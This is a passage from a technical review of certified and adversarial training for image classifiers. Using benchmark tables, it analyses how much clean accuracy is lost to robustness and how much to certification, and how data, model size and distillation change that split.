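The CTBENCH benchmark by Mao and colleagues comes close to the three-way comparison needed to measure the split. It reports results for ordinary, adversarial and certified training of CNN7, a plain seven-layer convolutional network used in most recent work on certified training. In the table, the adversarial method is PGD and the certified method is MTL-IBP. The first three columns of figures show clean accuracy, and the last two show differences in percentage points.

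| Dataset and radius | Ordinary | Adversarial | Certified | Loss due to robustness | Loss due to certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 99.18% | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.74% | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 78.82% | 2.60 | 9.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 54.28% | 12.56 | 24.43 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 35.97% | 1.18 | 10.81 |

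Certification accounts for 79% of the total accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 66% at 8/255 and 90% on Tiny ImageNet. This extra loss doesn't seem to bring extra robustness. At 8/255 the PGD network had 35.93% accuracy under attack and the certified network had 36.02%, although the certified network's clean accuracy was 24 points lower. At 2/255 the certified network had lower clean accuracy and was also nearly five points less accurate under attack.

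The ordinary network is the weakest part of this comparison. Mao and colleagues list tuned settings for every robust method but none for ordinary training. Better tuning might raise the ordinary network's 91.27% accuracy, which would also increase the loss due to robustness. The PGD network at 8/255 is also a poor example of adversarial training. EDAC, a newer adversarial training method, reached 78.95% clean accuracy and 42.48% accuracy under attack on CNN7. Using EDAC instead of PGD hardly changes the split (12.32 points lost to robustness and 24.67 to certification), but the certified network is then clearly less robust than the adversarially trained one.

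### How expressive losses work

An expressive loss must rise continuously from the adversarial loss at $\alpha=0$ to the relaxation loss at $\alpha=1$. MTL-IBP does this in the simplest way, by averaging the two:

$$L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adversarial}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

CC-IBP averages one step earlier. Let $z_{\text{adv}}$ be the correct class's lead over each other class on the attacked image, and $z_{\text{IBP}}$ the lower bounds that IBP gives for the same leads. CC-IBP blends the leads and then computes the loss once:

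$$L_{\text{CC}}=L\big((1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,z_{\text{IBP}}\big)$$

In SABR, $\alpha$ sets the radius of the small box around the attack to $\alpha\varepsilon$. SABR shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the allowed region.

A very small $\alpha$ can still have a large effect. Suppose there is one rival class, the correct class leads by 2 under attack, and the IBP lower bound on the lead is $-8$. The adversarial loss is $\log(1+e^{-2})=0.127$ and the IBP loss is $\log(1+e^{8})=8.000$. With $\alpha=0.01$, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.206, and 39% of it comes from the IBP term, which has a weight of only 1%. The CC-IBP loss is only 0.139, because it is computed from the blended lead, which is still 1.9. MTL-IBP therefore needs a smaller $\alpha$ for a similar effect. On CIFAR-10, De Palma used 0.004 for MTL-IBP and 0.01 for CC-IBP at 2/255, but 0.5 for both at 8/255.

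### What happens as training relies less on the bounds

Weakening the bounds in MTL-IBP and similar methods at first raises clean and certified accuracy together, as in the earlier experiment with SABR's box size. In CTBENCH's tests on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, past a certain point clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy collapsed. Melis and colleagues found the same pattern on Tiny ImageNet when they lowered $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 in a variant of MTL-IBP. Accuracy under attack rose along with clean accuracy.

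Certified accuracy rises and then falls as the pressure from the bounds eases, because a certificate requires both a correct answer and a finished proof. Under strong pressure, proofs are easy but the network gets many images wrong. Easing the pressure gives the verifier more correct answers to work on, but eventually the network becomes so hard to analyse that the verifier runs out of time.

The CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 show how much the split between accuracy lost to robustness and accuracy lost to certification has changed. The three middle columns give the certified accuracy of the same networks under three verifiers: IBP alone, CROWN-IBP, and MN-BAB, a branch-and-bound verifier run for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

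| Training | Clean | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BAB | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

MTL-IBP had higher accuracy than IBP on all three measures, by 11.3 points for clean accuracy, 8.4 for certified accuracy and 11.6 for attack accuracy. Clean and certified accuracy rose together, as in the dropout result on SVHN, so improving one doesn't necessarily require lowering the other. The architecture, training data and radius were the same, so at least 11 points of IBP's loss in clean accuracy were avoidable. Chance can't explain the gain, because certified accuracy varied by well under a point between training runs. These results don't show that the remaining loss is also avoidable.

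The gain also depends on the verifier. IBP checks alone can certify 54% of images with the IBP-trained network and less than 1% with the MTL-IBP network, so with that verifier the trade-off was real. Expressive losses shift work from training to verification. Accuracy recovers when they do, which is good evidence that it had been lost to restrictions imposed to make the proof easier. In CTBENCH, 1.53% of neurons in the MTL-IBP network switched on or off near a test image, against 0.97% in the IBP-trained network, as one would expect if IBP training had suppressed more of these neurons than robustness requires.

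At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 48.51% with IBP to 54.28% with MTL-IBP, but certified accuracy rose only from 35.28% to 35.41%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Some of the loss in clean accuracy was avoidable here too, since the MTL-IBP network certifies as many images. But after seven years of work on certified training, researchers hadn't found a way to certify many more images with ReLU networks of this kind.

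It is unclear whether that plateau is a limit set by the data. Six certified networks in CTBENCH tended to fail on the same images. At 8/255, 5,206 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified for any of the six, compared with an expected 766 if the failures had been independent. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty, but the six networks share an architecture and all six training methods use IBP, so the common failures could equally come from the method. At least one network had a certificate for 47.9% of the images, well above the best single network's 35.4%. Those extra images aren't individually impossible to certify, although a single classifier might be unable to cover all of them at once.

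### Progress or movement along a curve

A higher clean accuracy is not always progress, because most methods have a setting that exchanges robustness for accuracy. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, made this point by drawing whole curves. They trained networks on

$$\kappa\,L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{robust}}$$

for many values of $\kappa$, and plotted clean accuracy against the average radius at which IBP could certify a test image. With $\kappa$ tuned, FAST-IBP roughly matched the accuracy and robustness of the later SABR. Judged this way, what looked like a better method was another point on much the same curve.

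This result doesn't carry over to current practice because Nurlanov and colleagues verified every network with IBP alone. That badly understates methods designed for a strong verifier, such as SABR. For SABR at 2/255, the table above shows that IBP certifies 12.12% of images and MN-BAB certifies 63.61%.

The joint gain at 2/255 must come from a better tradeoff curve, because moving along a curve where more accuracy means less robustness can't improve both. The gain at 8/255 is less certain. Mao and colleagues chose settings to maximise certified accuracy and treated clean accuracy as secondary, so an IBP network tuned with clean accuracy in mind might recover some of the 5.8 points with a small loss of certified accuracy.

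Nurlanov and colleagues also proposed a method that did improve the curve. It trains each image at the largest radius IBP can currently certify for it, up to a maximum, instead of using the same radius for every image. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 18% of the maximum, compared with 9% for FAST-IBP. Both results use the same verifier, so this is decent evidence that a uniform radius wastes accuracy. It doesn't show how much accuracy is lost to robustness and how much to certification, though, because training an image at a smaller radius relaxes both requirements.

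### Teachers and students

Two recent methods allow a closer comparison between adversarial and certified training because both start from an adversarially trained network. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns partly from the outputs of an already trained teacher network. De Palma, and Melis and colleagues, both used the CNN7 architecture for the adversarially trained teacher and the certified student.

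De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the two networks' features, meaning the activations just before the last layer. For each feature $i$ it computes IBP bounds in the student, then blends each bound with the student's value under attack, using the same $\alpha$ as in CC-IBP. This gives a blended lower bound $l_i$ and upper bound $u_i$. With $t_i$ for the teacher's value on the unaltered image, the training loss is

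$$L_{\text{CC}}+\beta\sum_i\max\big\{(l_i-t_i)^2,\;(u_i-t_i)^2\big\}$$

The added term is small only if the student's features stay near the teacher's throughout the blended range. De Palma set $\beta$ to 5 divided by the number of features.

Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, uses the teacher's class probabilities. It is MTL-IBP with a different adversarial part:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

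KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the original. With an ordinary label, the adversarial loss keeps falling however large the correct class's lead grows. If the teacher gives 70% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", the loss is lowest when the student's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by $\log(0.7/0.2)=1.25$. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the adversarial loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

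The table compares each teacher with its student, with losses in percentage points. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Source | Dataset and radius | Clean: teacher | Clean: student | Loss | Attack: teacher | Attack: student | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 81.55% | 6.68 | 73.26% | 70.71% | 2.55 |
| De Palma | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 55.13% | 23.03 | 41.62% | 36.80% | 4.82 |
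| De Palma | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 43.78% | 3.40 | 34.17% | 32.30% | 1.87 |
| De Palma | ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 28.17% | 12.13 | 25.34% | 17.87% | 7.47 |
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 9.46 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 4.02 |
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 19.86 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 5.30 |
| Melis and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 6.72 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 2.02 |

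Neither publication reports the clean accuracy of CNN7 after ordinary training. If we use the 91.27% from CTBENCH, De Palma's CIFAR-10 results show a loss of 3.0 points to robustness and 6.7 to certification at 2/255, and of 13.1 and 23.0 points at 8/255. The CTBENCH figure comes from a different training setup, so the robustness losses could easily be off by a point or two. There is no published figure to use for ImageNet64.

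In every row the student is worse on both measures, as De Bartolomeis and colleagues found for older methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. But clean accuracy falls much more than attack accuracy. At 8/255, De Palma's teacher classified 36.5% of test images correctly but failed on them under attack (78.16% clean accuracy minus 41.62% attack accuracy), compared with 18.3% for the student. About 18 of the 23 points of lost clean accuracy therefore correspond to correct answers that an attack could have overturned anyway, and only five to answers that had withstood attack.

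This may give some support to the view that robustness itself reduces accuracy. Certified training seems to remove fragile correct answers, as adversarial training does, but more thoroughly. Perhaps it behaves like adversarial training at a radius larger than the stated one. The two kinds of training would then affect a network similarly, but the loss still wouldn't be necessary for robustness at the stated radius. If the attacks are a fair measure, the student's robust share at that radius is also smaller than the teacher's.

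Melis and colleagues also trained AD-CERT without its IBP term, so that the student learned from the teacher under attack with no pressure towards certification. At 2/255, the student had 88.64% clean accuracy without the term and 79.21% with it, compared with 88.67% for the teacher. At 8/255, it had 77.08% without the term and 53.49% with it, compared with 78.95% for the teacher. Including the term also lowered attack accuracy at 8/255, from 41.64% to 36.46%. Distillation alone therefore reduced clean accuracy by less than 2 points at either radius, while adding the IBP term, whose only purpose is to make the network provable, reduced it by about 9 and 24 points. I know of no cleaner isolation of the loss due to certification, provided the other settings were the same in both runs.

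### What the gains from distillation show

Distillation from an adversarially trained teacher helps certified training, so certified training can use some of what adversarial training learns. The table compares CC-Dist with CC-IBP, which is the same method without a teacher. The student figures are averages over six training runs, and the last column shows how much of the gap between the teacher and CC-IBP distillation closed.

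| Dataset and radius | Teacher, clean | CC-IBP, clean | CC-Dist, clean | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 79.83% | 81.59% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 54.13% | 55.18% | 4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 41.31% | 43.86% | 43% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 26.41% | 28.62% | 16% |

Certified accuracy also rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points in three of the four settings and didn't change measurably in the fourth, CIFAR-10 at 8/255. So part of the loss due to certification was again avoidable, this time without changing the bounds or the verifier, using a remedy from adversarial training. At the small radii, this is the most direct evidence of transfer between the two kinds of defense.

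It is less clear that the student benefits from the teacher's robustness. De Palma repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with an ordinarily trained teacher. The student's clean accuracy was 81.48%, compared with 81.55% with a robust teacher, but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the 63.50% of CC-IBP. De Palma concludes that a robust teacher is essential. That seems right for certified accuracy, but the gain in clean accuracy apparently requires only an accurate teacher. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues found a smaller difference in certified accuracy, with 35.85% for a robust teacher and 35.37% for an ordinary one.

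Better teachers don't reliably produce better students. Melis and colleagues tried four adversarially trained teachers at 8/255, with clean accuracies from 73.55% to 78.95%, and the AD-CERT students all reached between 53.17% and 53.90%. On Tiny ImageNet, De Palma replaced the CNN7 teacher with a residual network that was nearly four points more accurate. The student became about a point worse, although the new teacher had trained for only 30 passes through the training data instead of 100. If the students only needed to learn how to be accurate and robust, a better teacher should have helped. The results fit better with a student that can't represent what the teacher learned while keeping its bounds tight.

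### How far to trust the split

How the accuracy loss divides between robustness and certification depends on which adversarially trained network is used as the midpoint. AD-CERT's main student at 8/255 has 53.69% clean accuracy, 37.6 points below ordinary training. With the teacher that has 73.55% clean accuracy as the midpoint, robustness accounts for 17.7 of those points and certification for 19.9. With the 78.95% teacher, robustness accounts for 12.3 and certification for 25.3. The two teachers have almost the same accuracy under attack, 41.99% and 42.48%, so neither is obviously the right choice. Certification accounts for more of the loss in both cases, but only slightly more with the 73.55% teacher.

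The way De Palma chose and trained the teachers adds to this uncertainty. He chose them for how well their students performed, not for their own accuracy. The teacher and student in each "matched" pair share an architecture, a dataset and a nominal radius, but not a training schedule. On CIFAR-10, he trained the teachers for 30 epochs and the students for 160 or 260, with a different optimiser.

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified methods train on larger attacks than the adversarially trained teachers did. CC-Dist uses attacks of up to 4.2/255, and AD-CERT and CTBENCH's MTL-IBP use attacks of up to 4/255, because larger attacks improved the results. The teachers were trained on attacks of 2/255. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, doubling the radius from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points. Their network was different, but a few points of the apparent loss due to certification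 at 2/255 may really be due to robustness at a larger radius. The results at 8/255 aren't affected, because the training attacks there stay within the stated radius.

The evidence that the teachers can't be certified is weak in places. Melis and colleagues tested only ten images per teacher, and the verifier certified none of them within 1,000 seconds. De Palma tested 500 images. For the CIFAR-10 teacher, he certified 1.2% of them at 2/255 and none at 8/255, which is convincing enough. On Tiny ImageNet, however, his verifier certified 17.4% of the images for the teacher, compared with 32.6% for the student. A network with a true rate of 17.4% would fail on ten random images in a row about 15% of the time, so ten failures don't show that the rate is near zero.

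The first 500 images aren't always representative. De Palma's ImageNet64 student had 5.6% certified accuracy on them but 13.96% on the full test set, a difference far too large to be chance. This matters little for the split between robustness and certification, which uses only clean accuracies from full test sets. It does matter for the claim that accuracy was lost in exchange for certificates the teacher lacked. On Tiny ImageNet, the teacher had no certified training but still had more than half as many certificates as the student.

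### A different proof method at 8/255

The plateau at 8/255 is specific to ReLU networks trained with interval bounds. At that radius, SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz architecture built on $\ell_\infty$ distances, certifies about five percentage points more of the test images than CC-Dist, with almost the same clean accuracy. De Palma lists SortNet at 54.84% clean accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy, compared with 55.13% and 35.52% for CC-Dist.

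SortNet's certified accuracy is higher than the CC-Dist student's accuracy under attack, 36.80%, so even a perfect verifier could not bring that ReLU network level with SortNet. The data therefore did not cause the plateau, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may be fundamentally limited at this radius.

SortNet does not recover the lost clean accuracy, however. Its robust accuracy is at least 40.39%, close to the 41.62% accuracy under attack of De Palma's adversarially trained teacher, but its clean accuracy is 23 points lower. Two very different proof methods thus give about 55% clean accuracy, compared with 78% for adversarial training. This loss is hard to explain by interval bounds or unstable neurons alone, since SortNet's certificates use neither. Any efficient proof may require something that lowers accuracy at large radii, or the two architectures may have separate weaknesses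 of similar size. Nobody has published ordinary and adversarial training results for SortNet alongside these figures, so we can't tell how much of its 23-point deficit comes from the architecture and how much from the certificate.

SortNet's advantage also depends on the radius. At 2/255 it has 67.72% clean and 56.94% certified accuracy, about the same as plain IBP training and far behind CC-Dist's 81.55% and 64.60%. On Tiny ImageNet it trails CC-Dist by 18 points in clean accuracy and nearly ten in certified accuracy. The accuracy lost to certification therefore depends on the proof method and the radius, and a figure measured for one method can't be generalized to all certified defenses.

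## Whether findings on data, model size and overfitting carry over

If adversarial training and certified training lose accuracy for the same reason, whatever reduces the loss in adversarial training should also help certified networks. Researchers know a lot about how adversarial training responds to more data, larger networks and longer training, and some have run similar experiments on certified training. Most of these experiments used 1-Lipschitz networks, so there is less evidence about training with relaxations.

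### Why robust classifiers need more data

For the task with two overlapping classes that Schmidt and colleagues studied, a single training example is enough to build an accurate classifier. A classifier that also resists $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to $\varepsilon$ needs a number of examples that grows with the number of inputs $d$ at least as fast as

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

so quadrupling the number of inputs nearly doubles the requirement.

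*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, by Prach and Lampert, summarises this result and also describes work by Raghunathan and colleagues on a regression task where adversarial training makes test performance worse. Raghunathan and colleagues argued that the extra examples don't need human labels. An ordinary network can label new images, and its labels will mostly be right if nobody has tampered with the images.

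Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The best accuracy under attack reached during training rose from 53.3% to 59.8%.

Prach and Lampert prove a much stronger result about data, for a task on which a perfectly robust classifier exists. For $n$ training examples, each input has $d=\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+7$ features. The first $d-1$ are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, so each input sits at a corner of a hypercube. A rule $\phi$ assigns each corner a label, with no pattern to the labels. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number $\delta$.

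An ordinary classifier can always get the label right by reading the sign of the last feature. But an attacker can set that feature to zero with a change of size $\delta$, so a robust classifier has to get the label from the corner itself. One such classifier rounds the first $d-1$ features to the nearest $\pm1$ and applies $\phi$, which works against any change smaller than 1. However, a learner sees the values of $\phi$ only at the corners in the training data and has to guess at all the others.

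There are $2^{d-1}$ corners, at least 64 times the number of training examples, so a test input rarely falls on a corner the learner has seen. Averaged over all possible rules, robust accuracy is therefore at most

$$\frac12+\frac{n}{2^d}<51\%$$

With 50,000 examples (the size of the CIFAR-10 training set), the task has 23 features and about 4.2 million corners, and the limit is 50.6%.

The proof covers every learning algorithm, so it applies to certified training as well. Unlike in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, enough data would remove the conflict completely. With less data, a learner that ignores the last feature also has a clean accuracy close to 50%. Robust training can therefore greatly reduce clean accuracy even on a task where robustness and accuracy are perfectly compatible, which would reconcile the third view with the poor results in practice. But like the earlier theorems,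 the proof doesn't explain the extra loss in certified training.

### Data and fragile directions in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on parts of the CIFAR-10 training set to see whether real images behave similarly. They made proportionally more passes through the smaller subsets, so that all networks trained for equally long. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 by about five points. More computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit soon levelled off.

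At that rate, going from 62% to 92% certified accuracy would take six doublings, or 3.2 million images. This extrapolation is risky because the curve on MNIST flattened as accuracy approached 100%, and when Prach and Lampert added up to a million computer-generated images to CIFAR-10, the gains eventually shrank for networks of fixed size. Covering the whole input space with data is infeasible. Prach and Lampert estimate that it would take at least $10^{31}$ images before a typical test image had a neighbour within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.

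Prach and Lampert also looked for a counterpart in real images to the hypercube's tiny last feature. Principal components are perpendicular directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. An attacker can easily overwrite an image's value along a direction in which images hardly vary. They kept only some of CIFAR-10's 3,072 components and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on those.

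| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network: test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The last 2,560 components hold 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy using them alone. The 1-Lipschitz network gets nothing useful from them. This result supports the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that photographs contain predictive but fragile features, and it uses a definition of "feature" that is much easier to inspect.

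The second row is hard to reconcile with the first view, though, because the ordinary network still reaches 91% without any of those components. Most of the information in the small directions must therefore also be present in the larger ones, and a network that ignores the small ones needn't lose more than about three points of accuracy. The first 512 components may also contain fragile patterns, so this doesn't measure all the accuracy lost to robustness. But it suggests that the 1-Lipschitz network's main difficulty is using the large directions well.

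### Generated images

Adversarial training benefits greatly from artificial data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) showed that images from generative models could improve its results well beyond the previous best, and Bartoldson and colleagues later used up to 300 million such images.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues tried the same remedy on certified networks in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), later published as *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024). Their diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures, was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the generated images contained no outside information. They trained four network designs with built-in Lipschitz bounds, using batches of 30% real and 70% generated images. The table compares each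 network, at the best of three amounts of generated data, with the same network trained equally long on real images only.

| Network | Norm and radius | Clean: real only | Clean: with generated | Certified: real only | Certified: with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 76.62% | 81.42% | 64.39% | 69.05% |
| GloroNet | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 79.33% | 80.28% | 65.21% | 68.12% |
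| $\ell_\infty$-dist Net | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.19% | 62.02% | 34.00% | 37.53% |
| SortNet | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 54.81% | 54.75% | 36.50% | 41.78% |

Certified accuracy rose in all four cases. Clean accuracy rose in three, by almost five points for two of the networks. This suggests that certified networks lose some of their clean accuracy because they have too little data, as in adversarial training. SortNet gained only in certified accuracy, because its certificates covered larger radii. Its 5.3-point gain also somewhat overstates the improvement. SortNet with dropout had reached 39.72% on real images alone, so the gain over the best earlier setting was about two points.

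The networks that gained most from generated images were those with the largest gap between training and test accuracy. Removing dropout from SortNet widened that gap from 4.2 to 12.9 points and lowered certified accuracy on real data to 37.44%. With generated images, the version without dropout did better, as one would expect if overfitting had been limiting its accuracy.

The gains from adding generated images level off early. LOT's certified accuracy was 68.93% with one million images, 69.05% with five million and 69.03% with ten million. Training for longer helped more, with an increase from 200 to 600 epochs on five million images adding 1.6 percentage points.

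These results don't show that certified training has less use for data than adversarial training, because the certified experiments were much smaller. Altstidl and colleagues ran each experiment on a single graphics card, and an epoch included only 35,000 generated images. Even over 600 epochs, LOT was trained on 21 million draws, or about two for each image in the largest set. Adversarial training also has diminishing returns, but at a much larger scale. Brau and colleagues report that Bartoldson and colleagues used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations on their best network and that, according to the fitted formula, closing the gap to its plateau near 90% would take about $10^{30}$, a billion times more.

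In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) gained up to eight points of certified accuracy by training with generated data. They think the generated images help because they are easier to classify than real ones. They argue that a 1-Lipschitz network gains little robustness from hard images, and that diluting these with easy ones makes it easier to learn a robust boundary. If so, generated data may help partly by simplifying the training task, which is a different effect from relieving the shortage of examples described in the theorems.

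Hu, Leino and colleagues also filtered their images with a model trained on 940 million images, as Prach and Lampert point out. Their 78.1% certified accuracy at 36/255 may therefore be partly due to information from outside CIFAR-10, unlike the results of Altstidl and colleagues.

These findings don't show what more data would do for IBP or the expressive losses. The four designs that Altstidl and colleagues chose get their certificates from the architecture, and a network whose interval bounds are hard to keep tight might respond quite differently.

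### Larger networks

Mądry and colleagues found that small networks can collapse under adversarial training. Larger networks also seem to lose less accuracy on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the wide network used by Mądry and colleagues lost about five points less clean accuracy than the narrower one used by Tsipras and colleagues, though the two groups used different training settings. Rice and colleagues varied the width of one architecture and found that the widest networks had the best accuracy under attack.

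Networks trained with IBP can use only some of this extra capacity, since width brings diminishing gains and depth soon stops helping. De Palma and colleagues also had trouble with depth when they used PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network common in work on adversarial training. They could not directly apply pure IBP training with the usual settings, because the bounds widen from layer to layer and the IBP loss was already enormous before training started.

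MTL-IBP didn't solve the problem. At 8/255 it produced almost no images that IBP could certify. A third expressive loss, Exp-IBP, multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

$$L_{\text{Exp}}=L_{\text{adversarial}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

Suppose the adversarial loss is 2, the IBP loss is a million and $\alpha$ is 0.1. MTL-IBP then has a loss of about 100,000, nearly all from the bounds, while Exp-IBP has a loss of 7.4. A smaller $\alpha$ would keep the bounds from dominating MTL-IBP's loss, but they would then have hardly any influence once they became tighter. Exp-IBP reached almost 20% certified accuracy with IBP bounds on this network, far below the 35% that a seven-layer network reaches with IBP training, though the verifiers and training schedules differed. Here the proof method keeps the finding about adversarial training from carrying over, as expected under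 the second view.

For 1-Lipschitz networks, a larger network helps if there is enough data. When Altstidl and colleagues deepened LOT from 10 to 40 layers using only real images, certified accuracy rose from 63.81% to 64.39% and clean accuracy didn't improve. With five million generated images, the deeper network was about one percentage point better on both measures.

Adding capacity has also been technically difficult. The best 1-Lipschitz networks use orthogonal matrices, which don't change a vector's length, so that the bound for the whole network stays tight. Most methods convert an unrestricted matrix into an orthogonal one at every training step, which takes a lot of computation. Hu, Leino and colleagues observe that the leading networks tend to underfit, meaning they don't fit even their training data well.

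Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed much of this obstacle. They start with an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at each step, so it stays orthogonal up to rounding and approximation errors, which they correct once per epoch. Ordinary convolutions are a further difficulty. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign. They therefore mix neighbouring pixels with plain shifts and leave the learning to the orthogonal matrices. This let them train networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet, in the $\ell_2$ norm:

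| Network | Parameters | Clean, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet with generated data | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

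At radius 1, clean accuracy more than doubled compared with LiResNet. The architectures differ, but in a more controlled test on 400 of the classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt fourfold raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers beyond 64 helped little. At radius 36/255, however, BRONet with generated data comes within half a percentage point of the certified accuracy of a network more than twenty times its size.

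On ImageNet, certified training still gives much lower clean accuracy than adversarial training. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) used a ResNet-50, which is far smaller than the largest LipNeXt. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy was 75.2% after ordinary training and 59.8% after adversarial training at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3. The largest LipNeXt has 41.0% when trained for certificates at radius 1, with training radii of up to 1.5. That is about 19 points lower than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, even though the radius is much smaller. Larger networks have reduced the accuracy lost to certification on ImageNet, but most of the loss remains.

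The CIFAR-10 results are more encouraging. With 512 million parameters and the filtered images of Hu, Leino and colleagues, LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Its clean accuracy is close to the 94% that Prach and Lampert's ordinary network reached with only real images. An ordinary network of the same size trained on the same data would presumably exceed 94%, and the radius is small. Even so, the result rules out a large unavoidable loss at this radius, and achieving it required only more capacity and data.

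Numerical and coding flaws could inflate certified accuracy, but they do not affect clean accuracy. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the calculation. GloRo, the method behind GloroNet, has had worse problems. A standard way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping too soon makes the certified radii too large. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference code.

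### The same architecture with and without robustness

The poor clean accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks might come from their unusual layers. They lack several standard components, such as batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Prach and Lampert tested this by building one architecture and training it with a loss that has an adjustable setting $t$:

$$\text{cross-entropy}\left(\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\frac{s}{\operatorname{std}(s)+t}-y\Big),\,y\right)$$

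Here $s$ is the list of class scores, $\operatorname{std}(s)$ is their standard deviation, and $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. At $t=0$, only the relative sizes of the scores matter, so the network can classify images by tiny margins. A larger $t$ shrinks small scores. For example, if their standard deviation is 0.01, $t=0.1$ divides the rescaled scores by 11. The network then has to produce margins that are large in absolute terms, which certificates require in a 1-Lipschitz network.

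| Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| $t=0$ | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| $t=0.1$ | 76.8% | 61.7% |

The architecture can therefore classify almost as well as an ordinary network, and the loss of 16.4 points comes from training it for large margins. This agrees with Béthune and colleagues, who argue that the Lipschitz constraint alone does not reduce accuracy. We can't tell how much of the loss is due to robustness and how much to certification, because there is no adversarially trained version of the network to compare with. Intermediate values of $t$ gave intermediate results, and no value gave both good accuracy and good certified robustness.

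More data or capacity might improve a fixed architecture's trade-off curve. LipNeXt's 92.7% and 81.7% lie far above this curve.

### Robust overfitting

The test accuracy of ordinary networks usually keeps improving with longer training, even after they fit the training data perfectly. Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images instead peaks, typically soon after the first drop in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and then falls while robust accuracy on training images continues to rise.

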